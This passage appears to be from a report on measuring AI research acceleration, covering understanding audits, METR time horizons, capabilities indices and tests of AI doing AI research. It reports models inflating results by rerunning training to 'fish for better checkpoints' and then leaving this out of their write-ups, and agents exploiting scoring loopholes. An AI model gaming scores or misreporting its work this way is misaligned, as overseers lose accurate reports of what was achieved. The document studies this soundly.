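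The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The board relies mainly on the record of the first meeting, so that the team gains little by studying beforehand. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. The company is not allowed to punish individuals for a failure, because people who feared punishment would be more likely to hide what they don't know.

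### How much a sample can reveal

If researchers do not understand a share p of contributions, the chance that n random audits find at least one such contribution is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows what 30 audits could find.

| Share not understood | Chance that 30 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Over 99.9% | 9 |
| 10% | 96% | 22 |
| 5% | 79% | 45 |
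| 2% | 45% | 114 |

Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but would often miss a rare one, even if it affected something critical. The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, their chance of finding at least one when the true share is 10% falls from 96% to 79%, the same as if the share were 5% and they recognised every failure. Even if all 30 teams passed a perfect examination, the true share could be almost 10%.

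A rising failure rate would be a better warning sign than a single failure, because researchers presumably failed to understand some of their work before AI too. But a rise is harder to detect. If the true rate doubled from 10% to 20%, 30 audits would find three failures on average before the change and six after it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Auditors could detect a rise more easily if they also counted minor gaps in understanding, which should be more common. They would also have to report random audits separately from audits of work chosen for signs of trouble, because including the chosen work would exaggerate the overall rate.

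Even a clear rise in the amount of AI-written work that researchers don't understand would not show that AI development was accelerating, because a company could cause the same rise by cutting its research staff and leaving the remaining researchers with more work than they could follow.

### Objections to audits

Running the audits would take a modest amount of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would occupy two auditors for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the work of training the auditors and giving them access. Finding qualified auditors may be harder than funding the audits, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access may be reluctant to fail its teams. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues propose is to require outside audits and bar companies from choosing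 their own auditors.

Audits could slow research much more than the hours spent in meetings suggest, because teams would need time to understand their work and would have to stop if they failed an audit. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI companies are already accepting more outside scrutiny, and that their leaders have good reason to keep track of their own systems. But they admit that competition could lead companies to weaken the audits, and think rules that bind all competitors would be the best protection. Audits would still slow research. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it, and requiring deep understanding would make review even slower. Bodkin and colleagues accept this, and describe audits as partly a way to slow research down.

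Teams might also study for the examination or secretly use AI to answer. Short notice and unplanned follow-up questions should make this harder. Close supervision would also be necessary. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. Last-minute studying does some good for safety, because someone ends up understanding the work, but it makes audits a worse indicator because it hides how well the team understood the work when it approved it.

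People may still need to understand AI-written work that passes its tests. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. Tests can also give people false confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents on several tasks. They ran tests and inspected output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

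Anthropic found that having Claude review every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai, all of which skilled engineers had missed. If AI reviewers improve enough, a company might understand less of its code each year and still release fewer defects. Its defect record would then look reassuring even as its staff lost the ability to judge the research they were approving.

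## Tracking AI capability over time

Researchers could lose track of their own company's work even if AI were not improving any faster, so evidence of acceleration has to come from measuring AI's progress directly. The main measures are time horizons, capabilities indices and estimates of algorithmic progress. Time horizons and Epoch AI's index both suggest that progress sped up in 2024. Both measures have since become less reliable, because the best models now pass most of the tests that earlier models failed.

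### How METR measures a time horizon

METR assembles tasks, mostly in software, and has skilled people attempt them. A task's difficulty is the average time taken by the people who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and s sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and a model may finish in minutes a task that takes people five hours.

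A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. For an 80% success rate, its horizon was only about one hour, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

METR's first data, published in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the task collection and expanded it from 170 tasks to 228, which changed the apparent rate of improvement for the same models.

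| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Older models scored worse on the new tasks and recent models scored better, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new collection an improvement but thinks it contains a slightly different mix of difficulties. Anyone watching for an intelligence explosion would have to rule out a change in the tasks as the cause of a shorter doubling time before treating it as a warning.

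The new collection also had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported results on a set of longer and more open-ended tasks. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

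A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. That is extremely fast but not clearly faster than before, because the new figure falls between METR's January estimates of 4.3 months for the period since 2023 and 2.9 months for the period since 2024. An intelligence explosion should eventually shorten the doubling time itself, and the update alone does not show this.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two examples from a report by MIT Technology Review. Models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's researchers judged none of them clearly useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

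AI's failure at designing evaluations matters more for an intelligence explosion than its failure at philosophy, because it is evidence about whether AI can choose good research directions. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how a model might pass without having the ability being tested.

Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. This was already a problem in March, when Cotra, who works at METR, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The model succeeded at so many of the tasks that METR had few failures with which to estimate its limit. Two months earlier, Cotra had predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The interval extended from close to what Opus 4.5 had achieved to far beyond that prediction.

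Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but calibrating them takes a lot of specialist time. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or about 80 working weeks, even if everyone succeeded. Judgement tasks also need experts for marking, because a computer cannot mark the answers, and experts may disagree.

### How firm the trend is

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published nine days after the update, reanalyzed METR's data. METR treats the time a human takes on each task as exactly known, although it may come from one or two attempts or from a guess. The reanalysis carried this uncertainty through to the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

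The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. People also differ greatly in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as the spread between them would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could really be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

The trend still holds because an error that multiplies every human completion time by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to more skilled people. These people would finish faster than typical professionals, so METR would underestimate the length of the long tasks and, as a result, recent progress.

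Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated horizons for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

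This may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour nine months later. Much of that gain came from crossing the easy stretch below 30 minutes. This can't explain the growth since then, because Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes.

It is also unclear whether benchmark horizons apply to real work. METR researchers found, in a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their internal work. The extrapolation for 1 September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours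 at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compared each company's figure with an estimate for the same model, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

The 26.7 hours was converted from capabilities-index scores rather than measured in a test, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. A constant gap wouldn't affect the measured pace of progress, but Naam finds that the gap is widening because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. If this continues, horizons measured on tidy tasks will exaggerate how fast AI is improving at research. Four months of data from one company is too little to confirm this.

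### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. Understanding AI describes how MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020, became outdated. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Because scores are now close to that limit, a chart of them would wrongly suggest that AI progress had almost ended. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

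A capabilities index avoids this by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores respond to capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. If α is 1, the model scores 73% when C is one unit above D, 88% when it is two units above, and 95% when it is three units above.

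A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare models that never took the same test, because different benchmarks have some models in common. If one model beats another on an old test, and a third beats the first on a newer test, the index can place all three on the same scale. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force progress to look smooth.

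The scale's units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense test, and Epoch AI rescales the results for its public index. On the original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so one unit is slightly less than the improvement between them. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

Index scores also predict time horizons fairly well. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, each additional unit multiplies the horizon by about 40, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which is a doubling about every four months.

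*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects to all such capability scales because nobody has shown that an index point always represents the same amount of capability. The scores may put models in the right order without showing how much better one is than another. Suppose an index rises from 10 to 20 to 30 in successive years. Squaring every score gives 100, 400 and 900, which preserves the order but turns a steady rise into an accelerating one.

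This is a serious problem for any claim based on the shape of one curve. An acceleration is more credible if it appears on scales built in different ways, as it did in 2024 for both the index and time horizons. But agreement between those two is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely heavily on tasks that computers can grade.

### What can change the slope

Benchmarks near their maximum provide little information about the best models. Where α is 1, a model needs only 0.04 units of extra capability to go from 50% to 51%, but 0.42 units to go from 97% to 98%. A few faulty questions can therefore considerably shift the estimated capability of a model that scores near the maximum. If errors in a benchmark cap scores at 93%, even a perfect model will appear to have room for improvement. An index dominated by such benchmarks would make progress seem to slow down.

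When nearly every model scores close to zero on a very hard benchmark, the data give little information about how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates its difficulty. The estimates will change as better models arrive, and because the method fits all models and benchmarks together, older models' capability scores can shift too.

The mix of subjects also affects how models rank. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predict, and worse on one that requires understanding images. Adding more coding tests would raise Anthropic's models relative to Google's. Anthropic maintains its own version of the index, which uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online profile *Epoch AI*. Scores on the two indices are therefore not directly comparable.

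The same data can look like ordinary progress or a breakthrough, depending on which models are compared. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the company's index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd contrasts this with outside estimates that put the model on trend on Epoch AI's index. A commenter on his essay pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's scores, but the second converted them for comparison with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos was far above the trend line for Anthropic's own models but roughly on the line for the whole industry. Anthropic had been behind on the index, so it may have been catching up.

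Todd gives two other explanations that do not involve AI improving itself. A single result can be a fluke, and Anthropic may have increased computing power for Mythos by an unusually large amount that it cannot repeat.

Revenue has a similar problem, although Todd likes it as a measure because it is hard to game. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so combined growth would have risen as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company's growth had sped up.

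The best-documented acceleration in the index began in 2024. Epoch AI dates it to April and finds that the top score grew about 90% faster after that than in the previous two years. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with the shift to reinforcement learning that may explain the faster growth in time horizons. Epoch AI compared several measures and found acceleration on three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on another, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

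### Separating algorithms from computing power

An index combines the effects of better methods with those of bigger training runs. To separate them, Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k · log F + b

F is the number of calculations used to train the model, k is how much capability grows with computing power, and b is the quality of the methods. Algorithmic progress is the growth of b, converted into the computing power it saves.

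Companies usually improve their methods and buy more chips at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from families of models that one company trained with the same recipe at different sizes. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is 5.9, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

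At that rate, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, or slightly more than half of the total growth of 0.55. Computing power would add the rest if it grew about 4.5-fold a year.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Algorithmic progress a year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

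The sixfold estimate is therefore very uncertain. If k is small, computing power accounts for less of the improvement and better methods account for more. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but have no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume a better method saves the same proportion of computing power at every scale, although other estimates suggest the proportion is larger for big models.

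This uncertainty makes the returns to research, r, uncertain too. If research effort tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, sixfold algorithmic progress would make r about 1.6, enough for fully automated research to accelerate itself. But the full range, from onefold to fiftyfold, would allow r to be anything from 0 to about 3.6.

Analysts outside the companies also have to guess F. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, provides some rare inside information. It reports that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Public estimates of the computation used to train these models have typically been too high.

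Overestimating F makes a model's methods look less efficient than they are. If a company used a quarter of the computing power that analysts assumed, its methods were four times as efficient as they calculated. This changes the estimated yearly rate of improvement only if the overestimates have grown over time. A fourfold overestimate every year would leave the rate the same, but one that appeared over a single year would make a 24-fold improvement look sixfold. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so his account does not mean that progress could continue unchanged without new chips.

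Companies can also follow pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published its loss trend in November, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Loss falls smoothly and never reaches a maximum score, but it doesn't reflect anything a model learns during later reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives several examples, with capability measured on Anthropic's index.

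| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss, yet it scores 12 points below o3. An acceleration driven by reinforcement learning could therefore leave the loss trend unchanged. Loss also depends on the text and code a company uses to measure it. oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared directly, not the figures themselves.

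### How long a doubled pace would take to show

Even a perfectly constructed index would need time to reveal a change. Suppose that AI has been gaining 1 index point a month and the pace suddenly doubles to 2. A new leading model appears when the change begins and another every two months after that, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. An analyst fits a straight line to the new scores and compares its slope with the old pace. The standard error of the slope is

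3 / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where tᵢ is the release date of each model in months and t̄ is the average date. After eight months there are five models, at months 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their squared distances from the average date add up to 40, so the standard error is 3/√40, or 0.47 points a month.

| Months since the change | Models | Standard error of the new pace | Increase of 1 point a month, in standard errors |
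|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.06 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.36 | 2.8 |

The change passes two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, after about eight months. By then AI has gained 16 points, which would have taken 16 months at the old pace. A larger acceleration would be detectable sooner, but AI would have gained just as much by then. If the pace quadrupled, it would take four months to detect, and AI would again have gained 16 points.

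More frequent releases help less than more accurate scores. With a new model every month, detection would still take about seven months. If the error were halved instead, the change would reach almost two standard errors after four months. The assumed error of 3 points is larger than the uncertainty in some scores. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. But models also scatter around the trend because some are larger or better trained than others, which has the same effect as measurement error.

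An analyst could react sooner by extending the old trend line and looking for scores above it. After six months, a typical new model would be 6 points, or two standard errors, above the line. But one unusually large training run could also produce a score that high, so the analyst would need scores from more models to tell a one-time jump from a lasting increase in pace.

The example also makes detection easier than it would be in practice, because the analyst knows the old pace exactly and when it changed. Ho and colleagues tested a method that has to estimate both. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubled pace within two to three months. But when nothing had changed, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, then at the average false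 alarm rate, an alarm would be right only about 23% of the time, even if the method never missed a real change. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

When applied to real data, the method detected a rise in growth from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. This 1.95-fold acceleration was the clearest in the data, but it fell just short of the method's twofold threshold. Lowering the threshold to include it would have led to more false alarms.

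Outsiders learn of an acceleration later still because companies use new models internally before releasing them. If the models in the example came out two months after the company started using them, the public would learn of the doubled pace after ten months instead of eight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the trend in Anthropic's public models alone could be one jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Including its internal models makes that interpretation much harder to defend and raises the estimated acceleration on Anthropic's index from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

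## Tests that give AI systems whole research problems

A capabilities index can show that AI is improving faster, but not whether AI can do the research that would keep the improvement going. Several groups tested this in 2026 by giving AI systems research problems and comparing their work with that of human researchers. The best model used its experiments more efficiently than experts did when a problem had a clear score, but models fell far short when they had to invent a training method or answer an open question.

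### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The test supplies the problem, so it measures only the other two abilities. It has eight unpublished tasks, including selecting training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. In a sample task that is not part of the test, the researcher gets about five billion tokens (word fragments) of messy web text in nine languages. The goal is to choose the 500 million tokens that best train a small model to predict clean text in all nine.

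To separate judgement from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, which always runs Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The model under test then decides what to try next. It sees its score on one dataset, but its final score comes from another that it never sees. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time within five days.

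The comparison group was 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same budget and coding agent but no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The baseline for each task is the best expert attempt, while a model's result is the average of six attempts.

Efficiency here means how little chip time a model or expert needs to reach a given score. Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn take the weaker attempt's final score and find when the stronger one first reached it. If the model needed 20 hours to reach the score at which the expert finished after 40, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert needed 10 hours to reach the score at which the model finished after 40, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. They combine the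 results with a geometric mean, so a 2 on one task cancels a 0.5 on another.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differ so much between the eight tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of them, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed its result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

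Models achieved this mostly by combining known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found no component new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either, as 20% of their submissions tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified a published component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a method, so the test cannot show whether models are less inventive than people.

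Models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

### The three-month doubling

Among leading models, the compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0) after that. Jaffe and Sherburn tested every model's release date as the point of change and chose the one that best divided the data. But the quality of the models' final results, measured as a share of the expert's improvement over a weak starting solution, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear change of pace.

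These trends are compatible because extra chip time adds less and less to the score as an attempt goes on. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours and 1 after 40. A model with a final score of 0.8 then has a multiplier of 0.25, and one with a final score of 1 has a multiplier of 1. If final scores double every 14.6 months, models take less than five months to get from 0.8 to 1, and this 25% rise in score quadruples the multiplier.

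The three-month doubling is therefore weak evidence that models are getting better ideas at a faster rate. It still matters for an intelligence explosion, because a company whose AI needs half as much chip time for the same result can run twice as many experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, at the recent pace, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes experimental computing about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues left this effect out of their model of the feedback loop. If the effect were included and AI directed all the research, algorithmic progress would sustain itself under most of their assumptions about how much it helps to have better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself under only about half of those assumptions, and under none of them once experiments took more than about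 30% of spending.

The result also changes forecasts. In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, better research taste can by itself make each doubling of AI research speed come faster than the last. This happens in 51% of simulations with forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, and in 88% with the rate from TasteVal. That calculation assumes that AI is improving equally fast at choosing which problems to work on, which TasteVal does not measure. Both calculations also assume that progress on one chip carries over to the huge experiments that AI companies run.

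More thinking might also reduce the need for chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 think for longer between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient. However, the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so the extra thinking may have made no difference.

### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI called InnovationEval. Models had to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times the TasteVal budget.

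On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved only 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye could not tell whether the models were cheating or confused. Either way, people would have to check every result, which would offset some of the time AI saves. A company that counted the improvements its AI systems reported without checking them would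 overestimate how much research the systems were doing.

SDPO is a demanding standard because it became the benchmark only after it had worked. Most human researchers with the same task and budget would probably fall short of it too. Sol's 15% therefore measures it against a successful idea, not against a typical researcher.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished, and they appeared to have memorised details of the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Models therefore have trouble both finding new ideas and carrying out known ones.

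METR reportedly got a more favourable result in early 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five insights on an unpublished task. But finding an insight is only part of developing a method that beats a strong alternative, and one task is weak evidence of how often a model would succeed on others.

### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with no score to improve. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data a prediction model receives have changed in character. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and separate credits for chips. The original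 authors then graded Claude's papers as they would a conference submission, in what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got 2 and the other got 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The agents and the authors also started with similar ideas.

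Both agents then gave up on those ideas much too soon, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

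AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. If AI can judge research reliably, companies could use those judgements to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment did not test whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

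GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the second question and OpenAI's own agent software. It found more realistic data, but it used up its budget in just over two days, leaving little for testing its best idea.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The larger problem is that they tested only two questions. Before the experiment, their collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would deserve at least a weak acceptance. If that were right, an agent would fail on both questions about half the time. The two rejections are therefore less informative than the detailed record of how the agents went wrong.

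### Why the results differ

| | TasteVal | InnovationEval | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI had to do | Choose experiments that raise a score | Invent a training method | Answer an open question and judge when the answer is good enough |
| Feedback during the work | A reliable score after each submission | Scores from long training runs | Written reviews by AI |
| Human standard | Best of two or more experts with the same budget | One successful published method | A paper good enough for a top conference |
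| Sample | 8 tasks | 1 method | 2 questions |
| Best result | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency | 15% of the human improvement | 2 out of 6 |

The groups also tested different models, but that can't fully explain their different results. Opus 4.8, which wrote both of the rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, or 0.80 when it also wrote its own code. So the same model was close to the best experts at improving a score, but far below the standard of a good paper when it had no score to improve.

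With a score, a model can check whether its last experiment helped, so it can make steady progress even if it can't judge when a problem is solved or when to abandon an approach. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant, and the experts might also have done worse without the score.

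Anthropic researchers reached a similar conclusion from experiments in which AI sought ways to train a strong model supervised by a weaker one. They think automated research is already practical where a computer can grade the outcome, and that the bottleneck is moving to designing good evaluations. METR had found no clearly useful evaluations among those that models designed for its judgement tasks.

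Models also seem weaker at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had discussed and rated. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, and the estimated agreement among people was 77%.

New methods were rare even when models had a score to guide them. In the latest speedrun experiments by Prime Intellect, agents worked without the internet, partly because earlier agents might have focused too much on other people's entries, but they still produced no fundamentally new method. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI research tasks, found three novel solutions and 16 that exploited loopholes in the scoring. The novel ones came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, not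 from stronger models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. An unusual solution is therefore more likely to exploit the scoring than to be a new discovery, and a high score is weak evidence of originality.

### Which result would be an early warning

The most useful leading indicator from these tests would be a model that regularly matches human inventions it could not have seen. Epoch AI used only one method, which is not enough to establish this. A better test would use ten methods published after the model's training data ended, fix the budget for each, and have people rerun the winning solutions. A model that matches one in ten on average would match four or more of the ten by luck only about 1% of the time, so a rise from one to four would be strong evidence of a new ability.

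Such a result could come before any change in the capabilities index, because a new training method improves scores only after a company has used it to build a model. Companies could also run thousands of copies of a model with this ability, though progress would still depend on how many experiments their chips allowed.

Models' skill at predicting experiments could show whether computing power is becoming less of a constraint on AI research, since researchers don't need to run an experiment if they already know the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed half the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing that the score would stay the same and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. If they reached 90% in 2027 instead, computing power would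 limit AI research much less than it does now.

TasteVal's comparison with experts may not be useful for much longer. If a model's first submission takes two hours of chip time and beats the expert's final score, its multiplier is 40/2, or 20, and cannot go higher however good the model becomes. Getting from 2.3 to 20 takes about three doublings, which would happen around the middle of 2027 at the current pace. The tasks leave room for much better scores, and Jaffe and Sherburn already measure the newest models against Opus 5 and convert the results. They could keep adding stronger models as reference points, but the results would be less and less informative about how AI compares with people.

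Tests based on published methods also go out of date when new models learn those methods. The SDPO paper appeared in January 2026, and the newest models had learned its method by October. Epoch AI plans to repeat its test but will need a new method each time. Shadow evaluations can use new papers before every conference, but each evaluation takes experts days to grade.
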